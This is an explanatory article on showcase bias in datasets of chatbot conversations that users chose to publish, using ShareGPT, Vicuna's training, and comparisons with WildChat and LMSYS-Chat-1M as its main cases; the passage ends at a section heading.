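# Showcase bias in chatbot conversations that users chose to publish

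## How choosing which chats to publish changes a dataset

Showcase bias is the overrepresentation of impressive, amusing or otherwise shareable chats in a dataset of chats that users chose to publish. ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and several other chatbot services let users turn a private conversation into a public web page, and people have been gathering such conversations into datasets since 2023. The best known is ShareGPT, named after a browser extension that made it convenient to share ChatGPT conversations, according to *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023). Developers train chatbots on shared-chat corpora (datasets of conversations that users published one by one), and researchers use them to study what people do with chatbots.

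Researchers usually call this problem self-selection bias. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations from public links on five services and warn that sharers probably pick the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a larger collection that absorbed ShareChat and still grows weekly, write that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". These descriptions don't quite agree, since people choosing appropriate chats would tend to leave out outrageous ones, and neither is based on a count of what the same people left unpublished.

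Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in an email to their landlord, and it moves two commas. That same afternoon, the user asks it to rewrite the email as a ransom note from the broken boiler, and the result is very funny. The user would almost certainly choose to post the ransom note, so a dataset of posted chats would include it and omit the grammar fix. The chats in that dataset would be real, but they would give a poor idea of how the user spent the afternoon with the chatbot.

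### What training does with a chat

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a large model fresh from its initial training continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. A model that has also had the later training answers the same question in two sentences and stops.

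Much of that change comes from fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on example conversations so that it answers in the same style. The training makes the example answers more probable, a small piece of text at a time. As Lambert explains, developers normally mask the user's side of the conversation, so the model learns to produce the answers but not the questions.

The example answers can come from people or from another model. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called an imitation model, and Lambert calls the general practice distillation. Published chats suit this purpose well because they all contain answers from a commercial chatbot.

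Other training pushes the model to raise a number called the reward. Developers often get the reward from preference ratings, which are judgments by a person or a model of which of two answers is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these ratings. In the usual version, which Lambert derives, the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance.

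Publishing a chat resembles half of a preference rating, because the user marks one answer as worth showing but leaves no record of the rejected answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved that retraining on outputs that users picked still acts as preference optimisation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed that repeated picking amplifies initial biases unless enough reference data is mixed in.

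### The sharing filter

The sharing filter is the process that determines which chats reach the finished dataset. It has four stages: who shares, which chats they pick, which links collectors find, and what cleaning removes.

A dataset of published chats leaves out people who never share any, however many chats they have. This matters whenever sharers differ from other users in their language, their work or the service they pay for. In the corpus that Yan and colleagues built, 18% of conversations are in Japanese, and no other language except English reaches 3%. Japanese speakers may have a great many chats, publish a larger share of them, or post the links where archives tend to look. The corpus alone is not enough to tell which of these explains the figure.

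Users next choose which chat to share. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* describes one button for sharing a whole conversation and another for sharing a single answer, with options on desktop to post directly to social networks. It lists showing someone "a notable example of a conversation" as one use, which is almost by definition showcasing. It also lists two uses for ordinary work, sending a chat to a contractor or client and keeping one as a reference point for later discussion.

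Collectors can only include published chats whose addresses they can find. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a store of saved web pages, for addresses that match the format of each service's share links. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported on a researcher who had found that many there. The *sharetrawl* maintainers also search security-scan databases, code repositories, Reddit, Bluesky, Hacker News and WeChat articles. Grok supplies about 10% of the conversations in ShareChat and about 33% of those in *sharetrawl*. Some of that gap must come from the different end dates, because ShareChat stops in October 2025 and *sharetrawl* continues to September 2026. But the *sharetrawl* maintainers attribute their platform mix to which chats are discoverable rather than how many people use each service.

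The way collectors find links can also weaken showcase bias. Google for a time indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had set to share. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a researcher's scrape of the results, which included discussions of confidential contracts, alleged non-disclosure agreements, and people trying to understand their relationships. Few people would choose to display such chats. Collecting links through a search engine therefore picks up chats that their owners meant for one reader, unlike collecting them from forum posts, where somebody wanted many people to see the chat.

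Cleaning is the last step. Yan and colleagues remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from the text. The *sharetrawl* maintainers run a child-safety screen before every release, withhold any conversation the screen fails to finish checking, and delete conversations on request. Researchers then make further cuts. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, kept only the English part of ShareChat and dropped the Claude conversations, whose export didn't fit their software. When users delete a ChatGPT conversation, they also delete its shared link.

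### The selection formula

All of this fits into one line of algebra. Let $x$ be a kind of chat, $p(x)$ the fraction of all chats that are of that kind, and $s(x)$ the share rate, the probability that a chat of that kind is published. Then the fraction of published chats that are of kind $x$ is

$$p_{\text{pub}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the fractions add up to one. It is also the average share rate, the fraction of all chats that users publish.

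The formula is Bayes' rule, with the fact that someone published the chat as the evidence. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) derive it this way for machine learning in general in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1934 work on sampling bias in studies of albinism, where the probability that a case is recorded depends on the case itself.

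Now suppose that users hold 1,000 chats, of which 900 are routine, 80 impressive and 20 amusing, and give each kind a share rate. (The rates are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| Kind of chat | Number held | Share rate | Expected number published | Fraction of all chats | Fraction of published chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 90% | 20% |
| Impressive | 80 | 2% | 1.6 | 8% | 36% |
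| Amusing | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 2% | 44% |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.45% on average | 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

Amusing chats make up 2% of all chats but nearly half of published ones, even though users publish only 10% of their amusing chats. Routine chats fall from 90% of all chats to 20% of published ones.

A bigger dataset doesn't correct this bias. A million chats with the same rates would yield about 4,500 published ones in the same 20–36–44 proportions, with less random variation around the wrong answer. Making everyone ten times as likely to share wouldn't correct it either, because a factor common to all the rates cancels against $Z$ and leaves the proportions unchanged.

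However, the result is very sensitive to the share rate of routine chats, because there are so many of them. If that rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, routine chats make up 56% of what gets published. Even a modest habit of sending colleagues and clients links to ordinary work would therefore make the corpus mostly routine. Amusing chats would still make up 25% of it, about twelve times their fraction of all chats.

 

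Collection and cleaning change the mix further. If collectors find a published chat of kind $x$ with probability $f(x)$, and cleaning keeps it with probability $k(x)$, the finished corpus contains each kind in proportion to $p(x)s(x)f(x)k(x)$. Suppose collectors work from forum posts and find 10% of the links to routine chats, 30% of those to impressive chats and 60% of those to amusing ones. With the original share rates and no cleaning, the corpus is 5% routine, 27% impressive and 68% amusing. The share rate $s(x)$ is an average over everyone who holds chats of kind $x$, so it can be high because people enjoy viewing such chats or because the people who hold them publish a lot of everything.

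### Skewed prompts and skewed answers

So far a chat has been a single object. For training it helps to split it into the prompt $q$ that the user typed and the answer $a$ that the chatbot gave, because a model under fine-tuning learns answers to prompts. What matters then is $p(a \mid q)$, how often the chatbot gives each answer when it receives a given prompt. The selection formula turns this into

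$$p_{\text{pub}}(a \mid q) = \frac{p(a \mid q)\,s(q,a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid q)\,s(q,a')}.$$

If the share rate depends only on the prompt, $s(q,a)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt and cancels. Suppose people publish every tenth boiler ransom note, good or bad. The published notes are then a fair sample of the ones the chatbot writes. The mix of topics is skewed, but the answers to each prompt keep their distribution. This seriously distorts any count of what people use chatbots for. It is much less of a problem for building an imitation model, because developers mask the prompts anyway. The topic mix still matters, since Lambert advises choosing prompts that resemble the model's intended work, and a model trained on the mix in the table would see few examples of fixing commas.

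If the share rate also depends on the answer, the published chats misrepresent how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer. Suppose a chatbot asked for a birthday poem writes a witty one 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, and users publish 9% of the witty poems and 1% of the plain ones. Half of the published poems are then witty. A model that imitates them faithfully will be witty half the time, five times as often as the original chatbot. This may be an improvement for poems, but the same effect amplifies any quality that makes users more likely to publish an answer, such as confidence or outrageousness, whether or not it makes the answer more useful.

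Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that, without outside data or further assumptions, one can recover the true distribution of answers given prompts if and only if selection is independent of the answer once the prompt is known. For the simplest case, they construct two worlds that produce identical data. In the poem example, one is the world just described. In the other, the chatbot is witty half the time and users publish 1.8% of its poems, whether witty or not. Both worlds yield the same mix of published poems at the same rate, so collecting more published poems cannot show which world they came from.

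Selection can depend statistically on the answer even when users don't consider the answer in deciding what to publish. For example, if paying subscribers publish more than other people do and their subscription gives them a stronger model, that model's answers will be overrepresented among the published answers to any given prompt. Comparing only chats from the same model version removes this source of bias, and Yan and colleagues record the version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Bareinboim and colleagues give the general condition. Selection bias can be corrected if some set of measured factors, together with the prompt, makes selection independent of the answer, and if unbiased data exist on how common those factors are for each prompt.

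The clearest example of choosing by the output comes from images. Ferbach and colleagues describe how the image generator Midjourney returns four images for one prompt, the user asks for a larger version of a favourite, and only the enlarged images enter a dataset called JourneyDB. Because all four images share the same prompt, the choice among them can depend only on the output. A chatbot user, by contrast, normally sees one answer and decides whether to post it. That decision probably depends at least partly on the answer, since ChatGPT has a button for sharing a single answer and people are unlikely to ignore whether a joke worked, but this is inferred from the button's design and common sense, not measured.

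### Recovering the share rate

Rearranging the selection formula gives a way to measure the filter:

$$\frac{p_{\text{pub}}(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{s(x)}{Z}.$$

A kind of chat's share rate is proportional to its frequency among published chats divided by its frequency among all chats. In the table, these ratios are 20/90, 36/8 and 44/2, or roughly 0.22, 4.4 and 22. Their proportions are 1 to 20 to 100, the same as those of the share rates, 0.1%, 2% and 10%. Calculating the rates themselves also requires $Z$, the fraction of all chats that users publish.

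Ecologists use this ratio to study which habitats animals prefer. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* defines an animal's selection of a habitat as proportional to the habitat it uses divided by the habitat available to it. Tracking collars record only where the animal went, so ecologists have to sample the available places separately, and an available place is not necessarily one the animal rejected. Similarly, Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that in machine learning an unlabelled example may be a good one that nobody got round to labelling. Many unpublished chats must likewise be good ones that users never got round to publishing.

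The denominator is hard to estimate because it requires a sample that includes unpublished chats. Researchers often have to settle for a consent-gateway log, which records all chats on a free service whose users agreed to this beforehand. *WildChat* (2024), which describes the best-known log of this kind, notes that its users probably lean towards the IT community and the Reddit forums where links to the service circulated, and that anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users dominate the log, compared with a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. If the gateway admits chats of kind $x$ at a rate $g(x)$, dividing a shared-chat corpus by the log gives something proportional to $s(x)/g(x)$, the ratio of the sharing filter to the gateway's filter.

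Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of the exchanges from ShareChat and 25.2% of those from WildChat. If sharing accounted for the whole gap, an exchange with a challenge or a request for evidence would be about 1.3 times as likely to be published as one without. But sharing may account for all of the gap or none of it, because the two collections differ in other ways. The ShareChat exchanges come from four services and the WildChat ones from ChatGPT alone, and the ShareChat conversations run about twice as long. Biswas and Lin also note that the collections differ in models and in how the chats were gathered.

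Users' own accounts offer a better denominator. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, the file that ChatGPT users can download includes a list of the conversations they have shared, so researchers can compare the same person's published and unpublished chats. They can then use the estimate described by Cortes and colleagues, which divides the number of chats of a given kind in the selected sample by the number in the full set. This estimates $s(x)$ without an unknown constant, at least for people willing to provide their chat histories and for chats they have not deleted.

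## ShareGPT and the training of Vicuna

Nobody can calculate share rates this way for ShareGPT, because its database held only the chats that people published. But its developers made their code public, and several research teams described what they downloaded, so researchers can still examine much of its sharing filter.

Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched the ShareGPT extension on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out. Tey announced it on Twitter: "Share your wildest ChatGPT conversations with one click." Until then, people had mostly posted screenshots, which were clumsy for long conversations. The extension added a "share" button at the bottom of the ChatGPT page that turned the conversation into a web page with its own link. *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022) reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days.

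The developers repeated the "wildest" line on the ShareGPT project page, where they also invited visitors to browse other people's chats, save favourites and leave comments. This probably encouraged people to share odd and funny chats more than routine ones. The most popular early pages included a five-paragraph explanation of the meaning of life, a request for a picture of the American flag, and a multiple-choice Harry Potter text game. Popularity depends on viewers as well as sharers, though, so these pages are a poor guide to the typical published chat.

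When a user pressed the button, a short script went through the messages on the page in order and labelled each one "human" or "gpt". It copied the user's messages as plain text and the chatbot's as HTML, the code that formats a web page. It then sent the conversation to ShareGPT's server along with the user's profile picture. The documented format had no field for the version of ChatGPT, so researchers who have only these fields can't limit a comparison to chats from one version.

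Tey and Eccleston also offered an API that let other people's programs fetch lists of published chats, 50 at a time. The lists could be sorted by newest or most viewed, with most viewed as the default. The order affects only partial downloads. With the default setting, these contain the most viewed of the chats that users chose to share, so both sharers and viewers determine what ends up in the dataset.

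### How LMSYS built Vicuna

LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley and four other universities, released the chatbot Vicuna on 30 March 2023. Their report, *Vicuna* (2023), describes a procedure that a university lab could easily afford. The team downloaded about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT through public APIs, converted the HTML to Markdown (a simpler format for marking headings, lists and code) and removed some conversations they considered inappropriate or low-quality. Then they split long conversations into segments of at most 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The limit for Alpaca, an earlier imitation model from Stanford, was 512 tokens.

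Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on the segments took one day on eight graphics processors. It cost about $300 for the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and $140 for the version with 7 billion.

LMSYS masked the users' messages in the usual way, so only the chatbot's messages counted towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go*, trained models on ShareGPT in the same way, with a loss that amounts to

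$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t_j \in Y} \log P_j.$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, $P_j$ is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it, and $Y$ is the set of tokens in the chatbot's answers. The sum leaves out the user's tokens, but they remain part of the context for later answers. A conversation with three exchanges therefore trains the model on three answers, and the third answer has the two earlier exchanges as context.

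Every answer token has the same weight in the training loss. If somebody publishes a long debugging session because of a joke at the end, the model trains on one funny answer and dozens of ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones contribute most of the loss. Publishing whole conversations therefore dilutes showcase bias somewhat, at least when the part worth showing is short.

LMSYS tested Vicuna on 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that included role play, coding and rough numerical estimates. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, generated the questions and judged the answers. It compared Vicuna with one other model at a time and scored each answer out of 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

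| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a percentage of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the basis for the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS marked the figure with an asterisk and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but people who repeated the figure often left out the caveat.

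The percentage is a ratio of points, and the points a model earns depend on which model it is compared with. Vicuna's 80 answers earned 704 points next to Alpaca's and 638 next to ChatGPT's. LLaMA, without any chat training, got 74% of Vicuna's total, so 92% is further from parity than it sounds. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Wang and colleagues later found that GPT-4's preferences correlate strongly with how many different tokens a model produces, which favours models trained on long answers like ShareGPT's.

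LMSYS kept using ShareGPT after Vicuna's first release. According to the page for *FastChat*, LMSYS's training software, the data grew to about 125,000 conversations. Version 1.5 of Vicuna, released in August 2023, started from Meta's newer Llama 2.

### The report about Bard

On 29 March 2023, the day before LMSYS released Vicuna, the news site The Information reported that Google had trained Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on ChatGPT's output. Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher, had resigned after raising the matter with chief executive Sundar Pichai and other senior managers. Devlin believed the Bard team "appeared to be relying heavily on information from ShareGPT", according to the passage 9to5Google quotes. Other employees thought this violated OpenAI's terms of service, which prohibited using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. According to Thurrott, one source in the report said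 Google had since stopped using the data.

Google's spokesman Chris Pappas told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used ChatGPT data for Bard, Pappas replied that he could share only the previous day's statement, BGR reported. The denial is in the present tense, so it does not rule out that Google used the data and then stopped. The specific claim about ShareGPT rests on what Devlin believed, and it remains unsettled whether Bard was ever trained on these chats.

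### Public copies and what cleaning removed

LMSYS declined to release its conversations, but other people put their own copies on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models and datasets. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* analyses two of them, known as 52K and 92K after their approximate sizes. Its researchers downloaded the first in April 2023 and the second, which contains the first, in June. They removed 2,708 chats with a single user message and no reply from the larger copy, which left 87,957. The larger copy therefore originally held 90,665 chats, which is closer to its usual description of "about 90,000" than to 92K.

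Even the larger copy may hold only a minority of the conversations people published. AI Tools Guide's *ShareGPT* (2023), an entry in a software directory from the same month, gives a total of 311,934 shared conversations. A directory is not the best source for this number, but if it is right, the copy holds about 29% of them. If whoever made the copy worked down the API's default list, the missing 71% would be the least-viewed chats.

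Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, also started from about 90,000 conversations. They removed repeated queries and everything a language detector didn't classify as English, which left about 50,000. Their set is close in size to the 52K copy but is a different selection. Wang and colleagues had 168,864 training examples because, like LMSYS, they split long conversations into blocks.

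The most detailed record of the cleaning is a script from FastChat. It deletes conversations with fewer than two messages, conversations in which the two sides don't alternate, and duplicates with the same first question and first answer. It also deletes chats containing ChatGPT's notice about too many requests in one hour. Chats that used plug-ins are dropped too, and since plug-ins weren't yet in general use in March 2023, this version of the script postdates the first Vicuna. LMSYS may have applied somewhat different rules to the original 70,000 conversations.

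Two of the script's rules affect the answers. One deletes any conversation in which either side mentions "openai" or "chatgpt", presumably to stop the new model from introducing itself as ChatGPT. But it also removes every refusal that mentions OpenAI, along with chats in which programmers wanted help with OpenAI's software.

The other pattern, named "regenerate" in the script, strips a counter such as "2 / 3" from the start of an answer. ChatGPT showed this counter when a user had asked it to generate an answer again. Some sharers had therefore seen several answers to the same prompt and published the one on their screen. This resembles the Midjourney case, where users pick one image out of four, although people also regenerate answers that broke off. Without the counter, researchers can't tell which answers had alternatives.

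Some people removed refusals on purpose. In *sharegpt dataset*, a discussion on a Vicuna model page, the Hugging Face user winglian asked LMSYS to train on ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered, a copy of the data with fewer responses of the "as an AI model" kind. The name is misleading, since making this copy took an extra filter. If ChatGPT refused a certain request half the time and the cleaning deleted every refusal, the request would be fulfilled 100% of the time in the chats left for training. Wang and colleagues took their data from the same repository, but from a folder labelled as the raw dataset with cleaned HTML, so their copy probably still had its refusals.

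### What people published

Gudibande and colleagues read examples from their training data and sorted them into categories. The largest was generation, which presumably means writing text on request, at 31%, followed by general question answering and coding at 16% each, brainstorming at 8% and chat at 6%.

These figures are for a mixture of roughly 87,000 examples, about 50,000 of them from ShareGPT. Most of the rest came from HC3, a collection of ChatGPT's answers to set questions. HC3 makes up nearly a third of the mixture, so one would expect the share of general question answering to be well above 16%. The reviewers may have looked mainly at ShareGPT chats, or they may have put many of HC3's questions in other categories. Either way, the percentages are a rough guide to ShareGPT.

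The requests were varied. Gudibande and colleagues compared each query in the mixture with the one most similar to it, using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. The average similarity was 8%, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions, a dataset of instructions that researchers compiled from existing language tasks. Wang and colleagues mention ShareGPT requests for programming help, résumé formatting, educational role play, pronunciation advice and fan fiction.

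*Early ChatGPT User Portrait* used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. Code and data processing was the leading theme in both copies, and business, writing and news also appeared. Its interpretation of the news topics is doubtful. In the chats added between April and June 2023, the researchers found a topic containing "messi" and "Korean" and read it as interest in a football match between Argentina and Korea. The same topic contains "URL", "result", "search", "query" and "web", which look more like words from a stock prompt for summarising web searches.

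English accounts for over 70% of the conversations in the larger copy and Simplified Chinese for about 6%, followed by Korean, French and Spanish. Japanese, the second most common language in ShareChat, isn't in the top five.

Half of the conversations have six messages or fewer, but the average is 16.5 and the longest has 998. The researchers suspect that people with extremely long chats never pressed "new chat" when they changed the subject. About 43% of the conversations end within four messages, but based on the published counts, they contain at most 7% of all messages in the dataset. A model trained on the full set would therefore learn mostly from long sessions.

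ShareGPT also has the longest average answers of twelve training datasets in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, about five and a half times as long as Alpaca's. They are nearly seven times as long as those in Baize, whose answers also came from ChatGPT but without users choosing what to publish. The prompts in ShareGPT and Baize are very different, so this gap doesn't show that people preferred to share long answers.

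None of this looks especially unusual. One explanation, based on the selection formula, is that routine chats are so numerous that they can fill much of a corpus even at a low share rate. Another is that coding didn't count as routine yet. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* connects the prominence of code with widespread astonishment at how well ChatGPT could write it, and topic labels don't show whether a bug fix was dull or amazed the user.

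The same uncertainty affects research that treats ShareGPT as a record of what users need. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ShareGPT requests with the tasks in research benchmarks. It found that design and planning were common among the requests, but that benchmarks largely neglected them or tested something different. This is good evidence that the benchmarks missed things people asked for, but weaker evidence of how often people asked for them, since a finished design or a travel plan is also something people would naturally show to others.

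### What became of the data

ShareGPT's developers disabled downloads "due to excess traffic", according to a copy of the project page stored in February 2024 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In a later copy, they announce that they no longer maintain ShareGPT and have discontinued API access. Reviewers on the Chrome Web Store were already complaining in early 2024 that the extension had stopped working. By then ChatGPT had its own share links, which left little need for the extension.

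The Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI are an example of an open project moving away from ShareGPT. For the first Tülu, in 2023, Wang and colleagues combined ShareGPT with six other datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced a successor with fully public training data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists the sources of Tulu 3's 939,344 fine-tuning examples, and the list includes WildChat but not ShareGPT. Some ShareGPT text could still be in the data, either within another dataset or among the small sources grouped as "other".

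Few developers publish their training data as completely as the Tülu team, so nobody can check most newer open models in the same way. Developers have little reason to train models to imitate ShareGPT's answers, which come from chatbots that current models far surpass, but they can still use its prompts and have a newer model answer them. This removes any bias that sharing introduced into the answers but leaves the bias in the prompts.

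Software still uses the ShareGPT name, though the site is gone. PyTorch's *ShareGPTToMessages* converts training conversations from "ShareGPT" format, which still labels each message with the "from" and "value" fields of the 2022 extension. vLLM, a program for running language models, has code for loading the ShareGPT conversations themselves. A user on its forum pointed out, in *ShareGPT implementation*, that the code uses only the first two messages of each conversation.

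## ShareGPT compared with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers have mostly judged how unusual ShareGPT's chats are by comparing them with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two logs of chats from users who had to agree to data collection before chatting. These logs also include chats that users wouldn't have bothered to publish.

### How researchers collected the two logs

For WildChat, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities put two chatbots on Hugging Face in April 2023, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them free without an account. According to *WildChat*, visitors had to accept an agreement about data collection and then confirm in a pop-up that their data might be published. The server recorded each message along with the conversation so far, and the team joined these records into whole conversations by matching text, IP addresses and browser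 details. The release runs to the end of April 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

About 30% of WildChat's traffic came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, so the free service probably attracted people who couldn't easily use the original. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of users in a larger release, which runs to July 2025, have only one conversation.

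LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, collected the other log on its website for trying and comparing chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models of their choice. The site was free, required no registration and obtained consent through its terms of use. Most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. The team deliberately kept duplicates and low-quality chats, and some groups of near-identical prompts look as if a script submitted them.

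Vicuna was the default model, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 together account for fewer than 15,000. Nearly half the answers therefore come from a model that LMSYS trained on ShareGPT. The log is useful for comparing what people ask, but of little use for studying how ChatGPT answers.

### Toxicity, language and length

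The WildChat team compared its log with ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The toxicity rates below are the percentages of messages that OpenAI's Moderation tool, an automatic classifier, flagged as sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise harmful. A turn is one user message and its answer.

| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Flagged user messages | 0.16% | 3.08% | 6.05% |
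| Flagged chatbot answers | 0.28% | 4.12% | 5.18% |
| Turns in English | 92.35% | 78.00% | 52.94% |
| Mean turns per conversation | 3.51 | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Mean tokens per user message | 94 | 70 | 296 |
| Mean tokens per answer | 348 | 216 | 441 |

Compared with ShareGPT, the toxicity rate for user messages is 38 times as high in WildChat and 19 times as high in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS-Chat-1M rates are less precise than the others because they come from a check of only 1,000 examples.

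Sexual content accounts for most of the gap in flagged messages. An appendix to *WildChat* puts the rate of sexual content at 5.93% in WildChat and 0.08% in ShareGPT, a 74-fold difference, but the main text attributes 88.5% of WildChat's flagged user messages to sexual content, which would make its rate about 5.4%. Without sexual content, ShareGPT's flagged rate is about 0.08%, and WildChat's is 0.12% or 0.7%, depending on which figure is right. The remaining gap is therefore somewhere between 1.5-fold and 9-fold.

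The language figures are harder to accept as a description of what people published. English accounts for 92% and Chinese for 0.19%, compared with a little over 70% and about 6% in the copy that *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* analysed. Counting turns instead of conversations could explain some of the difference in English, but is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold drop in Chinese. Someone seems to have already removed most of the other languages from the copy that the WildChat team used, which the paper does not identify.

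The conversation lengths also suggest that this copy of ShareGPT had already been split into Vicuna's 2,048-token segments. The average conversation in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* has 16.5 messages, or about eight turns, compared with 3.51 turns here. At about 440 tokens a turn, 3.51 turns come to roughly 1,550 tokens, which is consistent with segments of that size. If so, 3.51 is the average length of a segment, the published chats were longer, and ShareGPT's lead in length over WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M would be even larger than the table shows.

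If people publish the chats they put the most work into, published conversations should be longer. But WildChat's average length also depends heavily on the release. Yan and colleagues report an average of 1.61 turns for the 2025 release, in which the average user message has grown to 1,993 tokens. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes late in that release, made up of identical prompt templates for jobs such as translation. These look like programs using the free service in place of a paid one, and the study discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid them. People would have little reason to publish such exchanges, but they are also poor evidence of how people chat.

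WildChat's answers are longer on average than ShareGPT's, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that sharers favoured long answers. It doesn't prove that they were indifferent to length either, because the two collections used different mixtures of models.

### The coverage test

A corpus might contain every kind of request that people make even if its proportions are odd. The WildChat team tested coverage by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B separately on each dataset's opening prompts and measuring how well each model predicted the opening prompts of the other datasets. The score for a model trained on corpus $A$ and tested on corpus $B$ is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same loss as in Vicuna's training but averaged over the tokens of $B$'s prompts. A low score means that a model trained only on $A$ predicts $B$'s prompts well. The model trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's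 prompts better than any other except the one trained on ShareGPT itself.

That result may partly reflect dataset size, since the team trained on 70% of each dataset and the datasets differ greatly in size. In a newer version of the test, Suh and Chang (2026), *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, removed this difference by taking 40,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets. They trained models to write the user's side of a conversation from a summary of what the user wanted, and scored them by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

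| Training data | Perplexity on ShareGPT | Perplexity on LMSYS-Chat-1M | Perplexity on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 5.62 | 6.21 | 6.65 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.03 | 5.43 | 6.61 |
| WildChat | 6.02 | 6.14 | 6.41 |

Models trained on equal amounts of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M data predict ShareGPT equally well. The model trained on ShareGPT also predicts WildChat better than one might expect, with a perplexity 4% above that of the model trained on WildChat. The WildChat model's perplexity on ShareGPT is 7% above that of the ShareGPT model. (This test is easier than the first one because the summaries give the model the subject in advance.) So published chats don't seem to leave out much of what people ask for.

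However, neither test is sensitive to showcase bias, which changes how common each kind of chat is. Suppose a corpus contains every kind of prompt, but one kind is 38 times too rare, a distortion as large as the toxicity gap. A model trained on it will assign too low a probability to such prompts. If it has seen enough examples to learn what they are like, this adds at most $\log 38 \approx 3.6$ to the NLL of the whole prompt, because the model can identify the kind of prompt after the first few words. Spread over 94 tokens, the average length of a ShareGPT message, this adds about 0.04 to the NLL per token and 4% to the perplexity. If such prompts make up 6% of the test data, the overall perplexity rises by only about 0.2%.

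Suh and Chang also trained a classifier to tell datasets apart using only the users' messages, with obvious markers like redaction tags removed. It distinguishes ShareGPT from WildChat 86.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was still 83.2% after they matched the two datasets on task, topic, type of follow-up and length, so the datasets also differ in ways those features don't capture. But the classifier separates ShareGPT from ShareChat, the later corpus of published chats, 86.8% of the time. If publishing had a strong effect of its own on a dataset, two collections of published chats should be harder to tell apart.

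### Personal details in the two collections

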